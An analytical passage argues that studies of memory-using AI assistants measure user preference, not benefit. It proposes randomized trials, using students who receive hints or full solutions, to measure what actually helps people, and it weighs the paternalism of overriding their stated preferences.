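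*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how easily preference and quality can be conflated. It objects that existing evaluations don't establish whether using a person's stored information benefits that person, yet its own study asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. When the language model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their information in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9 per cent. When the developers told the model to use the information as much as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. This is good evidence that people dislike heavy-handed personalization, but it doesn't show which answers helped them. Shirali and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on choices don't necessarily reflect people's underlying interests.

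Measuring whether a response benefits people requires evidence of what happens after they receive it. A researcher could ask students which kind of help they prefer, assign the help at random regardless of their answers, and test them a week later. Suppose 200 students all prefer complete solutions to hints. If the 100 who receive solutions average 60 per cent on the test and the 100 who receive hints average 70, the hints taught this group more than the kind of help they preferred.

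The trial measures the average effect for the group, so some of those students may still learn more from solutions. To estimate the effect for each student, the researcher could repeat the random assignment across many topics and fit the same kind of model, with shared functions and personal weights, to the test results instead of the choices. The weights would then describe what helps each student learn rather than what the student likes.

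Test results are the right outcome only if the student's aim is to learn algebra. The solution may be more useful to a student who needs to finish the homework before a night shift. The researcher could show students their results and ask which kind of help they wish they had received. If students change their minds, that is some evidence that their first choice was a mistake by their own standards. If a student sees the results and still wants the solution, a developer who sends the hint anyway is relying on their own view of what is good for that student.
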